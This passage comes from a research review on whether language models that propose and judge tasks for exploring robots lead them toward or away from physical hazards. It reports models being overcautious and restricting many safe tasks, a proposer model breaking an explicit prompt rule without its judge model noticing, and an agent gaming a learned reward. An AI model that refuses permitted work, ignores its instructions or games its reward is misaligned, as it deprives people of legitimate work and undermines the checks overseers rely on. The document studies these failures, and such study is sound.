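| Model and job | Words about novelty | Words about usefulness | Words about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, judging in Crafter | "as many different skills as possible" | None | None |
| GPT-4, judging in BabyAI | "sufficiently different", "novel, diverse" | "at least worth learning" | None |
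| GPT-4, proposing in AI2-THOR | "sufficiently different", "novel, diverse" | "at least worth learning" | None |
| Claude 3 Opus, proposing in OMNI-EPIC | "Novel", "radically novel", "Creative or surprising" | "Useful according to humans" | "pose no harm to humans" |
| GPT-4o, judging in OMNI-EPIC | "Novel", "Creative or surprising" | "Useful according to humans" | None |

*OMNI-EPIC* gives GPT-4o permissive instructions for judging tasks. A task counts as interesting if it meets any one of five conditions: it is novel, it is creative or surprising, it is fun or engaging to watch, it isn't too easy for the robot, or people would find it useful. Tipping over a full kettle could pass just because the robot had never done it. In the run that the paper describes in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and GPT-4o rejected only one. Claude's proposals may already have been interesting,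 or the test may have been easy to pass.

Only one line in Claude's prompt mentions safety, along with human values and ethics. It covers harm to people but not damage to the robot or its surroundings. It may also have had little effect in a simulator, where no design can injure anyone. GPT-4o's prompt doesn't mention safety, so GPT-4o doesn't check whether Claude has followed the line.

Claude didn't always follow its other instructions. The printed prompt forbids tasks that require the robot to grab, pick up, carry or stack objects, which it can't do. Yet in a run of 200 cycles, Claude proposed picking up debris on a construction site, collecting dishes in a restaurant and lifting coloured cubes from a conveyor belt. If the researchers used the printed prompt for that run, Claude broke an explicit rule several times, and GPT-4o's check didn't catch the tasks. Claude could also disregard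 a single line about harm, and the check could miss that too.

Zhang and colleagues were aware of the gap. In an appendix to the OMNI paper, they warn that open-ended systems can produce outcomes that conflict with human values. They suggest using feedback from people or another AI model to make the model of interestingness less likely to choose dangerous tasks, but they leave open how well this would work.

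### What OMNI-EPIC proposed

Many of the tasks in *OMNI-EPIC* involve a risk of falling. The robot crosses bridges whose segments move up and down, or jumps over gaps of up to 1.5 metres. A fall ends the attempt and the simulator starts another, so it harms nobody and breaks nothing. These tasks don't show that Claude prefers danger, because the researchers started the archive with three tasks of their own, including a bridge with gaps, and their example environments included crossing lava on a boat. The prompt also suggested drawing on video games.

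Other proposals would be hazardous if someone built them. In one, the robot sets and clears tables in a busy restaurant while customers walk in and out. In another, it sorts bricks, metal and wood on a construction site with a moving bulldozer and a swinging excavator arm. As precautions, Claude gave the restaurant task a substantial penalty for hitting a customer or the furniture and a small one for breaking a dish, and gave the construction task a small penalty for touching a vehicle.

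These penalties fit the idea of a human safety prior, because Claude seems to have included the ordinary precautions along with the setting. But the precautions affect how the robot does the task, and Claude still chose to put the robot among moving people and machinery. The researchers picked these examples by hand to show the variety of results, so they don't indicate how often Claude proposed such scenes. All the language models in these experiments are also several generations old, and newer ones might choose differently.

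### Judging, generating and rewarding

A language model that only judges tasks, as GPT-3 did in Crafter, can't add a hazard to the list. An engineer could remove the knife before training, and the judge couldn't put it back. If the knife stays on the list, the judge can increase the time the robot spends on it, as in the kitchen example.

A model that generates tasks can introduce a hazard no engineer anticipated, such as a knife in a microwave. To prevent this, engineers have to rely on the prompt, the model's own tendencies and any later filter. A judge helps only if it checks for danger, and one that selects for novelty may let through the strangest proposals. The system also keeps generating until something passes, so its output depends partly on what the judge fails to filter out.

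In both of these designs, the robot earns its reward by completing a task and gets nothing extra for making the task look interesting. With a distilled reward, as in Sancaktar and colleagues' SENSEI, a small network learns to imitate a vision-language model's preferences, and the robot instead learns to seek situations that the network scores highly.

Goodhart's law is a greater concern here because the robot is now optimising for the small network's score. If the original model scored pictures of a gripper touching objects higher, the small network might give a high score to a gripper pressed against a hot kettle, even if its training data contained no such picture. The robot could find that score by trial and error and keep returning to the kettle. The original model could not correct the score unless engineers showed it the new scene and retrained the network.

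## The case that human-derived judgment steers robots away from hazards

A robot that follows prediction error may have to tip over a kettle to learn what boiling water does. A language model's training text already contains many descriptions of scalds, cuts and fires. The optimistic view is that this text gives the model a human safety prior, which influences which tasks it rates as interesting.

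### The argument in five steps

1. People write about what injures them and how to avoid it.
2. Language models learn this from the text.
3. When people call a task interesting, part of what they often mean is that it is worthwhile.
4. A model asked for interesting tasks will therefore favour tasks with a purpose.
5. Tasks with a purpose are less hazardous than equally new tasks without one.

People record their injuries. The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) in the United States collects about 500,000 reports a year from roughly 100 hospital emergency departments. Each report includes a short description of what happened. In one, a 19-year-old man grabbed a hot flat iron, and in another, a 56-year-old woman cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. Other records sort injuries by cause. *EMBGuard* (2026) uses a medical classification of the causes of injury and death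 to divide household dangers into seven types, including fire, electricity and sharp edges.

Prompts in *OMNI* and *OMNI-EPIC* treat usefulness as part of being interesting, though *OMNI-EPIC* doesn't require it. It is less clear that a preference for purposeful tasks would keep robots safe. It would rule out much of what attracts a robot driven by raw prediction error, since people seldom have a reason to break glass after glass or swing a robot arm at full speed. But people have good reasons to do hazardous things such as slicing bread, boiling water and cleaning ovens. A model could reject tipping over the kettle as pointless and still propose filling it and switching it on. To avoid hazards like these, the model would have to consider danger when choosing tasks, even if nobody mentioned safety.

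### What models know about injuries

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a set of test questions for language models built partly from the hospital reports. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro descriptions of injuries from 2023, and it wrote short scenes from the injured person's point of view, with instructions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, a slicer with an exposed blade, and the instruction is to forget the guard. The model being tested classifies the instruction as undesirable or not, and the researchers compare its answer with people's. The benchmark also includes questions about images and ethical dilemmas.

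Some of the questions are easy. Even someone who has never seen a mandoline could tell that an instruction to "forget" its guard sounds wrong. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. A second model criticised each scene, and the instructions were meant to be neither obviously safe nor obviously reckless. In one example, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model being tested has to choose the most likely injury from several options, judge how severe it would be, and work out what would happen if someone told the grandmother.

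| Task | Models | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an instruction is undesirable (ASIMOV) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7% |
| Judge whether an instruction is undesirable (ASIMOV) | GPT-4 Turbo | 90.6% |
| Identify the likely injury (ASIMOV-2.0) | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | 92.3% on average |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe (ASIMOV-2.0) | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | 88.7% on average |
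| Judge how an action would change the risk (ASIMOV-2.0) | Top models | 74% |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action (ASIMOV-2.0) | Top models | 66% |

These scores are strong evidence that models learn what injures people. On the first ASIMOV's injury questions, random guessing would score about 49%. But the models did worse when they had to judge the effects of an action, and a task proposer's job is to choose actions. They were also less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. A robot sees its kitchen through a camera, so the text scores probably overstate how well these models would notice danger there.

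Human writing is also mostly about human bodies. It describes picking up a wet glass by hand far more often than with a two-fingered clamp. In another part of ASIMOV-2.0, models received a rule about a particular robot, such as a lifting limit of 20 kilograms, and had to point to the objects in an image that the robot could handle. They broke the rule between 38.6% and 75% of the time. For the two models with detailed results, rules about the gripper's type and shape led to at least as many errors as any other kind of rule.

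Newer models seem to be improving. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) report that Google's robotics models beat Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% in text and 10% in video at identifying risks in scenarios based on injury reports. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the next model, ER 2, stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and restarted it once the area was clear. These are the developer's own results, and stopping for a person is different from choosing a safe task. Google DeepMind (2026) still tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work.

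### Knowing about danger and avoiding it

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text, can teach it that boiling water burns skin. That knowledge alone doesn't lead the model to prevent burns, since it would help the model continue either a safety leaflet or a villain's plan. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. A human safety prior could come from either stage, but a tendency to act on knowledge of hazards probably comes in large part from the second.

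An experiment by Sermanet and colleagues separates a model's knowledge of human judgments from its tendency to act on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's on 83.6% of the questions across all of ASIMOV. When the model was told to play a bad person whose sense of good and bad was reversed, agreement fell to 33.6%. If it had stopped using its knowledge, it should have scored about 50%, as random guessing did. The much lower score suggests that it often identified the human answer and gave the opposite one.

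Additional safety training can stop a model from going ahead with harmful goals, but it can also make the model too cautious about safe tasks. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 situations that a robot might face, some shown in one image and others in a sequence. The model had to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, adding precautions or calling a person. Before extra training, Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, went ahead with 78.5% of the harmful goals in the image sequences. After training on 40,000 safety examples, it went ahead with none, but the share of safe tasks in the sequences that it unnecessarily restricted rose from 10.5% to 71.9%.

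Qwen3.5-2B may already have had some safety training, so the comparison shows only what the extra examples added. The side effect would matter for a task proposer, because a model that classified most new tasks as unsafe might keep proposing familiar ones, such as wiping the counter.

A small amount of training can be enough to teach a model a narrow skill. Jindal and colleagues added 200 examples about robot limits to a model's training, along with a penalty for pointing at forbidden objects. The model then broke the rules less often than any of the major models they tested. This suggests that engineers can fill some gaps in human writing, at least for dangers they think to include.

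Refusal training has another limitation for task proposers, because it usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. When a robot's software prompts the model for an interesting task, the request is harmless, and any danger first appears in the model's answer. The model would have to detect that its own proposal was dangerous and discard it.

### How SENSEI uses GPT-4's preferences

Sancaktar and colleagues tested whether a model's judgments of what is interesting change what a robot explores. Their system, SENSEI, needs some experience before the model can help, so in the desk experiment a simulated arm first explored for a million steps using Plan2Explore, a method that rewards disagreement among several predictive models. GPT-4 then compared pairs of images from this exploration and chose the more interesting one, or neither. The images came from two camera angles because the arm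 sometimes hid the objects.

A small network learned to give higher scores to the images GPT-4 preferred, and these scores formed part of the robot's reward as it explored. The robot's world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, also learned to predict the scores, so the robot could estimate how interesting a situation would be before reaching it, without querying GPT-4 again.

SENSEI adds the interest score to a reward for disagreement:

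r = s + βd

Here s is the predicted interest score and d is the disagreement among the models about what will happen. The weight β is small when s is below a threshold and larger otherwise. The threshold moves with the robot's recent interest scores, so a situation gets the larger weight only if it is interesting compared with what the robot has seen lately.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and β is 0.1 below it and 1 at or above it. These numbers are invented.

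| What the robot does | Interest | Disagreement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves the arm in an unfamiliar way over an empty part of the desk | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Pulls the drawer handle in a familiar way | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Pulls the drawer handle in an unfamiliar way | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.20 |

The robot earns more reward by going to the drawer than by waving its arm, even though waving is less predictable. Once there, it earns the most by trying pulls with uncertain results. If GPT-4 had preferred images of the gripper holding a knife, the same formula would encourage the robot to pick up the knife and then move it in unfamiliar ways.

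In a dungeon game, Sancaktar and colleagues removed the disagreement reward, so the agent earned rewards only for reaching interesting situations. It often carried a key to a locked chest and then hovered beside it, because standing there with the key earned a high score, while opening the chest ended the game. GPT-4's preferences helped the agent find the chest, but it opened the chest more often when the system also included the disagreement reward, an older kind of curiosity.

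### Results on the simulated desk

The desk held buttons, two blocks, a ball, a bin, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. The researchers compared SENSEI with Plan2Explore and random network distillation (RND), running each method three times for a million steps. On average, SENSEI interacted with most of the objects more often than either other method. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, and RND mostly moved it around the centre of the camera's view, where it hit the buttons.

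On most of the desk's built-in tasks, such as opening the drawer, SENSEI also earned more task reward than the other methods, although it wasn't trying to complete those tasks. This supports the idea that a model asked what is interesting will favour purposeful activity. The preference didn't seem to depend on hints from the researchers. The robot interacted with the objects about as often when GPT-4 wrote the description of the desk as when a person did.

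The paper's impact statement says that aimless exploration can cause damage and that SENSEI is a step toward "potentially safer exploration". The researchers didn't test this. They measured interactions and task rewards, but not forceful collisions, damage or near misses. The desk had nothing hot or sharp on it, so GPT-4 never had to choose between an interesting hazard and a safe but interesting alternative.

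### Does more contact mean more harm?

SENSEI's success at reaching objects could make it more dangerous. A robot that opens drawers may find a knife inside, which can't happen while its arm is stretching into empty space. Expected harm is the number of contacts multiplied by the average harm per contact, so if SENSEI doubled the number of contacts, it would have to halve the average harm from each one to match the older method.

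The best reply is that robots explore in order to learn, so we should compare how much harm they cause for each useful thing they learn, rather than for each hour of exploration. Plan2Explore's unproductive arm movements can do harm too. Sancaktar and colleagues note that a stretch toward a block can push it off the table, and on a physical robot the same stretch could hit a person. If SENSEI learned to open the drawer in a tenth of the time, the arm would have less time in which to hit anyone. In the dungeon game, agents that had explored with SENSEI later learned the assigned tasks faster than agents that had explored with Plan2Explore.

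A human-derived score can also distinguish objects that an uncertainty reward treats alike. If the models disagree equally about what will happen to a sponge and a knife, Plan2Explore has no reason to choose the sponge, but GPT-4 could prefer it. This advantage depends on GPT-4 connecting interest with safety, and the researchers asked it only which image was more interesting.

GPT-4 also had no influence over the first million steps, which produced the images it compared. Those steps were harmless in a simulator, but on a physical arm they would expose people and objects to the same risks as the older method, unless engineers used existing recordings or let a person control the arm. Sancaktar and colleagues found that SENSEI partly reinforces the habits of this early exploration, so a robot that had spent it playing with the knife might return to the knife later.

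### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

The optimistic argument depends on models using what they know about danger without being asked. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared what models say about hazards with what they do about them. It added six kinds of hazard to simulated kitchens, such as a stove left on or a phone in a sink where the robot was about to wash a knife. One copy of a model looked at the scene and said whether it contained a hazard. Another copy planned a household chore in the same scene and was supposed to deal with the hazard before continuing.

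The table gives the models' average scores when they received both an image and a written description of the scene. A model counted as recognising a hazard only if it described the right one.

| Model | Hazards recognised when asked | Hazards dealt with during a chore |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 77.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |
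| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% |

Every model did worse when it had a chore to do, even though the instructions included an example of removing a different hazard. Gemini 2.5 Pro dealt with every fire hazard. It recognised 76.5% of the trip hazards when asked, but dealt with only 11.8% of them. The researchers tested it on only 100 examples because of the cost, so its scores for individual hazards are rough.

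Torres-Fonseca and colleagues argue that the models put finishing the chore ahead of safety. Qwen 3 VL 32B was generally able to plan, since it chose the expected action 80.7% of the time when no hazard was present. Most of the wrong actions were attempts to continue the chore. When a separate copy of the model gave the planner a warning, Qwen dealt with 32.5% of the hazards instead of 19.7%, but it handled fire hazards less well.

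*IS-Bench* (2025) offers a different explanation. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of its household tasks, but only 33.8% safely. The more capable models did much better when the prompt listed the exact hazards to address, which suggests that they had failed to identify the hazards on their own. The two explanations are compatible, since a model focused on completing a chore may not check for hazards. Either failure could lead a task proposer to suggest a hazardous task.

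Neither benchmark tests task proposal directly, and choosing a task may be easier than handling a hazard in the middle of one. A model planning a chore has to interrupt it to move the phone out of the sink, but a model choosing what to practise can pick the sponge instead. The best current models are also very good at rejecting openly harmful goals. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the six commercial models went ahead with at most 0.7% of harmful goals shown in single images and at most 2.5% in image sequences. These results are the best available sign that a strong model would seldom propose stabbing someone or setting fire to the curtains.

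Hazards that come with useful tasks are harder to handle. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, but only 56.1% of its answers for single images and 61.5% for sequences were fully correct. A fully correct answer had the right kind of response, identified any danger, and gave a suitable next action. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra failed to handle the situation properly 27.1% of the time even when it identified the danger and chose the right kind of response. A model that proposes boiling water could likewise give a sensible warning about steam but a poor plan for the kettle.

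The choice of model matters too. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a smaller model built for robots, went ahead with 24.8% of the harmful goals in single images and 83.5% of those in sequences. Engineers often prefer small models because they can run on the robot and respond quickly. But a task proposer can take several seconds between tasks, so engineers could use a larger model for that job even if a small one controls the arm.

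These models can also be too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 placed unnecessary restrictions on 49.2% of the safe tasks in single images. In SafetyALFRED, nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes with no added hazards. A task proposer that was similarly cautious might avoid some real dangers by rejecting unfamiliar tasks in general. Its hazard rate would then be low partly because it proposed fewer new tasks.

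### Inventing hazards on request

A model that can recognize what injures people can also invent ways to injure them. To test robots on dangerous scenes, Sermanet and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro how to make the scenes in ordinary photographs of homes and offices unsafe. It suggested adding a small child next to the robot in one photograph and a chainsaw in another. An image generator made the changes, and Gemini then wrote instructions for the new scenes, including one to grab the chainsaw and swing it around. The same model's judgments about which instructions could lead to injury matched people's about 90% of the time.

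In *Hazards in Daily Life?*, Song, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent household hazards so that robots could learn to deal with them. Its first suggestions were nearly the same, such as putting scissors in a box or storing them safely. The researchers then gave several copies of GPT-4 different roles and had them build on one another's ideas. A "gardener" mentioned sharp tools on a wet floor, an "engineer" mentioned exposed wires near water, and a "homemaker" added kitchen appliances plugged in beside the sink. The project produced 111 scenes.

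GPT-4 could also suggest remedies. Given the details of a scene but not told what was wrong, it could point out that a folding knife on a table might cut someone and propose putting it in a storage box. A robot that practised this task would have to handle the knife, but it would do so to remove a hazard. However, the researchers had asked for problems and solutions, so the example doesn't show that GPT-4 would propose putting the knife away if asked only for an interesting task.

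These examples don't refute the safety prior, because the researchers asked for hazards and had good reasons to want them. But the examples do show that a model that knows about danger can still propose it, and that the wording of the request strongly affects what the model proposes. A request for interesting tasks mentions neither safety nor danger, so the result depends on what the model has learned to associate with the word "interesting".

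## The case that human writing makes danger look interesting

A newspaper may report a kitchen fire but not a kettle that boiled normally, so a language model's training text makes kitchens look more eventful than they are. OMNI rests on the premise that people write about what interests them. If people also write about danger out of proportion to how often it occurs, a model asked for interesting tasks may favour dangerous ones. It could pick up this preference from human writing without measuring any prediction error.

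### What people leave unwritten

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In word counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006, they found that "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, almost four times as often as "breathed" and more than four times as often as "hugged". "Was late" appeared about 369,000 times, compared with 24,000 for "was on time".

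They also compared mentions of crashes with American travel statistics for 2006.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions of crashes or accidents | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is mentions divided by crashes. It is only a rough guide, because the web text covers many years and countries. Still, planes travelled about 650 times as far per crash as motorcycles did, and people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often.

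Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the gap. People leave out what their readers already know, so they seldom mention that a man has two legs. They also choose subjects that readers care about, so a report on a forest fire covers the people and homes lost but not the chipmunks. Injuries meet both conditions for being written about, since they are unexpected and readers care about them.

Many harmless things meet the same conditions. "Laughed" appeared more often than "murdered", and "won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race". A model that absorbed these patterns would favor jokes and victories as well as accidents. A system that learns from text also doesn't have to reproduce the text's proportions. In the output of Knext, a program that extracts general claims from a different collection of writing, the claim that people may breathe appeared more than twice as often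 as the claim that they may murder, partly because Knext discarded statements about murder that didn't mention a victim.

Reporting bias could make a model more careful. If most knives described in its training text cut someone, the model may overestimate how often knives cause injuries and therefore avoid knives. That would fit the models' frequent false alarms in SafetyALFRED.

### Which details a model passes on

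Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested what a model does with threatening material. Their method resembles the game of telephone. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten a story, leaving out information if necessary, and then to shorten its own summary. In most of the experiments, they repeated this once more. They ran five such chains per experiment, using material that psychologists had already tested on people.

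One experiment used reports on consumer products, including a fictional running shoe called Lancer. Some statements described a threat, such as a strap that could cause sprained ankles. Others described a mere drawback, such as fabric that might smell, or gave neutral information. ChatGPT tended to keep the threats and drop everything else. The share of threats it kept was an estimated 52 percentage points higher than the share of other statements, the largest difference in the study. When the researchers left out the threats, the share of drawbacks it kept was only 7 points higher than the share of neutral statements.

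Another experiment used a story about a girl flying to Australia. ChatGPT kept more of the bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, than of the good ones, such as a move to business class. The difference was about 12 points. The story also included ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly resolved these negatively, as people had in the original experiment.

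Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that people evolved to pay attention to threats and so wrote about them often, which made threats common in the model's training text. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a paper on methods for studying cultural evolution, also treats their result as a sign that these biases exist in human culture outside the laboratory.

The shoe experiment could support either side when applied to robots. The task was to pass on statements that would help a friend considering buying the product, and a careful friend would mention the sprained ankles first. Acerbi and Stubbersfield call the bias toward threats "possibly functional". They measured how much attention ChatGPT gave to danger, and a model can pay attention to a knife to keep the robot away from it. ChatGPT also favoured gossip and gender stereotypes, so its bias was not limited to danger.

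### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected most of the biases to last, because developers train models to avoid harmful output and few people would call an emphasis on threats harmful. Later studies of related questions have had mixed results.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran Gemini 3.0 Flash in chains of 100 steps. At each step, they asked it to share the important parts of a message with another AI agent. In one experiment, the message announced a new job and a move to Seattle. They wrote five versions, each with a different emotion, and ran 100 chains for each. At the end of each chain, they asked the model to share the message with a human reader. A language model identified the main emotion at each stage.

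| Original emotion | Messages that kept it after 100 steps | Messages that kept it when rewritten for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety survived 100 steps between AI agents, but most of it disappeared when the prompt mentioned a human reader, and more than half of the anxious messages became hopeful. Joy survived almost as well as anxiety between agents, so unpleasant emotions had no clear advantage. The anxious messages were also about starting a new job, which is quite different from describing a sharp blade.

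In another experiment, the text gave four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, including a safety argument about the risk of violence. After 100 steps, the messages contained on average 29% of the key ideas in the safety argument, compared with 27% for an argument about free speech and 15% for one about the university's reputation. When Ghafouri and Ferrara sent each argument through a chain by itself, the safety argument retained 28% of its ideas and the reputation argument retained 38%. The safety argument's ideas survived better than those of weaker arguments when they competed, but no better than those of a strong argument that didn't involve danger.

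Fear may be harder to remove than other negative emotions. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) studied how the AI features of three web browsers summarized 13,777 news articles. The summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, but toned down fear in only 21.2% of the fearful ones. They added fear to 11.7% of the articles that had none, and anger to 2.3% of the articles without anger. Overall, the summaries were still less fearful than the articles. These figures describe only tone, so a summary counted as calm could still list every injury in the original article.

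None of these results suggests that current models generally prefer threatening material. The 2023 result is still the best evidence for such a preference, but it comes from one old model and one prompt.

### Reading, watching and doing

People call something "interesting" when they would like to read about it, would like to watch it or think it is worth doing. A gas explosion is interesting to read about. A robot arm tossing a knife and catching it by the handle would be interesting to watch. Learning to hang up a wet mug is worth doing, though few people would read an article about it.

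Psychological research helps explain why danger fits the first two meanings better than the third. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino et al., 2025) mentions experiments from the 1960s, including Daniel Berlyne's, that linked interest to novelty, complexity and incongruity. Berlyne thought that incongruous things hold people's attention because they set up a conflict between competing responses. A knife in a microwave would be an example. Paul Silvia, a later psychologist, argued that novelty isn't enough and that people must also feel able to cope with what they encounter, which mainly means feeling able to understand it.

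A reader can cope with a gas explosion because they are only reading about it. That distance from danger also allows morbid curiosity, an interest in death, violence and injury that leads people to read about murders they would run from in person. Someone standing beside a robot arm doesn't have that distance. If a model learned what counts as interesting from readers and spectators, it could apply their preferences to robot tasks, where those preferences no longer make sense.

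That inference depends on several untested steps. The model would have to absorb the imbalance in human writing, connect danger with the word "interesting", and carry that connection over from stories to a robot's tasks. The connection with "interesting" is doubtful, because people who write about a fatal accident usually call it terrible or tragic. A model might learn from frequent descriptions that accidents are newsworthy without learning to propose one when someone asks for an interesting task.

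### How models' ratings compare with people's

Researchers have begun to compare how models and people rate interest, though not yet with household tasks. Mishra and colleagues asked 63 people to rate problems from school mathematics contests, and variations on them, from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

The researchers compared average ratings using R², which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. The R² between models and people ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the model. It was 0.72 between two halves of the human group, so the best models matched the average human ratings about as well as the two halves matched each other. However, the spread of most models' ratings was much less human-like. The researchers also asked what makes a problem interesting.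 Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad disagreed widely about how much each factor mattered, while most models gave nearly the same answer every time.

Models also tended to treat difficult problems as interesting. The R² between ratings of difficulty and interest was about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but averaged 0.47 for people. A robot's task proposer with the same habit might rate carrying a full pan of hot oil as more interesting than carrying an empty one because it is harder. Some hard tasks are safe, such as threading a needle, so a preference for difficulty would lead to danger only some of the time.

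Models agreed less with people when judging problems that other models had written. Three models wrote 90 problems, and the researchers discarded the invalid ones. People rated the rest fairly well, at around 60 on average. But even the model whose ratings best matched people's correlated with them at only 0.34, which could have been due to chance. *OMNI-EPIC* uses a similar arrangement, with GPT-4o judging tasks that Claude wrote. A model that shares people's taste in human-written tasks may not share their taste in tasks written by models.

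These results transfer only partly to robots. Mathematics problems aren't dangerous, so the ratings don't show whether danger makes a task more or less interesting to a model. The participants also had to think about each problem for at least a minute before rating it, which probably led them to consider whether it was worth solving. The agreement is therefore mildly encouraging, because it suggests that models can approximate people's sense of what is worth doing when the setting makes clear that "interesting" means "worth doing".

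A closer test would have people and models rate the same household tasks separately on how interesting to watch, how useful and how dangerous each one is. Researchers could then check whether, among equally new tasks, models rate the more dangerous ones as more interesting. No published study appears to have done this.

### Two prompts for one robot

Suppose an engineer shows a language model the kitchen counter and asks, "What would be interesting to see this robot do?" The engineer then starts over and asks, "What would be useful for this robot to practise?" The table lists four tasks that a model might consider. The tasks and verdicts are invented.

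| Task | Appeal to someone watching | Value as practice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a knife and catch it by the handle | High, since one slip would be dramatic | Very low | The blade could hit someone |
| Build a tower of wine glasses | High, since it may fall | Some, for gentle handling | Broken glass |
| Put a knife in the rack | Low | High, since people do it daily | The blade passes near people |
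| Fold a dishcloth | Low | High | Almost none |

The first prompt favours the top two tasks, and the second favours the bottom two. Asking for useful practice removes the stunt task but keeps one of the knife tasks, because some dangerous skills are useful.

The two prompts also suggest different numbers of attempts. Someone who wants to see a knife toss wants to see it done well once, but a robot practising the toss would drop the knife repeatedly. Most writing about such tricks describes performers who have already learned them, so it may make the tricks look safer than they would be for a beginner.

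If human writing makes danger look interesting, the first prompt should produce more hazardous tasks than the second, even among tasks that are equally new. If both produce hazards at the same rate, the word "interesting" probably isn't the cause. Engineers could test this without running a robot by collecting a few hundred answers to each prompt, using the same image and task archive, and having people count the hazards without knowing which prompt led to each answer.

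Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and the available hints conflict. ChatGPT's preference for the sprained ankles suggests that the first prompt might bring out more danger. But GPT-4's first ideas were tame even when Song and colleagues asked it for household hazards. A model that needs extra prompting to come up with an accident seems unlikely to propose one when asked only for something interesting.

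Many real prompts fall between these two. *OMNI-EPIC* accepts a task that is engaging to watch even if it has no use, and Sancaktar and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which of two images was more interesting. Both prompts let the model judge as a spectator would.

### Asking for what is worth doing

Engineers can reply that they write the prompts, so they can ask for useful practice without mentioning what would be interesting to see. Small changes in wording can have large effects. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, one request to write for a human reader changed the emotion of most of the anxious messages.

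*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a telephone-game study in which language models had passed on rumours with little distortion. The models had originally been prompted to be as accurate as possible, so the researchers tested prompts that dropped this instruction or asked for inaccuracy. They concluded that the models had retold the rumours faithfully because of the prompt, not because of a natural tendency. A preference for danger that appears under one prompt might also disappear under another.

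Safety training should also help. Current models rarely go along with openly harmful goals, so a strong one would probably reject the knife toss whichever prompt it received. It might still accept the tower of wine glasses, because the tower threatens the glasses more than the people, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests might not treat it as harmful. Safety training may therefore remove the most alarming stunts but leave those that only break things.

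Together, these replies greatly weaken the argument when the model is capable and its prompt is carefully written. The argument is stronger when the model is prompted to propose whatever is interesting, surprising or fun to watch, and when it has had little safety training.

A prompt that asks only for useful tasks may make the practice less varied, though. Asking for interesting tasks widened the range of tasks in *OMNI-EPIC*, and a robot that practised only plainly useful ones might spend much of its time wiping the counter. To keep the practice varied, the engineer would probably have to ask for useful tasks that the robot hasn't tried before.

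## The case that rewarding novelty outweighs the model's caution

A language model asked for useful tasks that the robot hasn't tried might first propose folding a dishcloth. A month later, the archive may be full of tasks with the dishcloth, the sponge and the mug but have none with the knife. On the third view, this gap matters more than whether the model rates dangerous tasks as interesting, because a system that keeps selecting tasks unlike past ones will use up the harmless ones. A cautious model only delays the point at which hazardous tasks are the most novel.

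If this is right, the risk depends mainly on how strongly the system rewards novelty. Replacing the model with a more cautious one would reduce the risk less than changing how the system chooses among proposed tasks.

### Four strengths of pressure

The gentlest way to get new tasks is to ask for variety. Cloos and colleagues did little more than this with their island agents, describing each one in a file as curious and easily bored, with no score that rewarded new activities. One agent drew figures on the ground in 25 consecutive hourly sessions, each time checking a list of the shapes it had already made and choosing a missing one, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. Another agent invented a game of throw and catch, then added greater heights, timing rules and more objects until it was juggling. A request for variety lets the model choose either kind of novelty, but a physical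 robot that kept making its games harder would be more dangerous than one that kept drawing new shapes.

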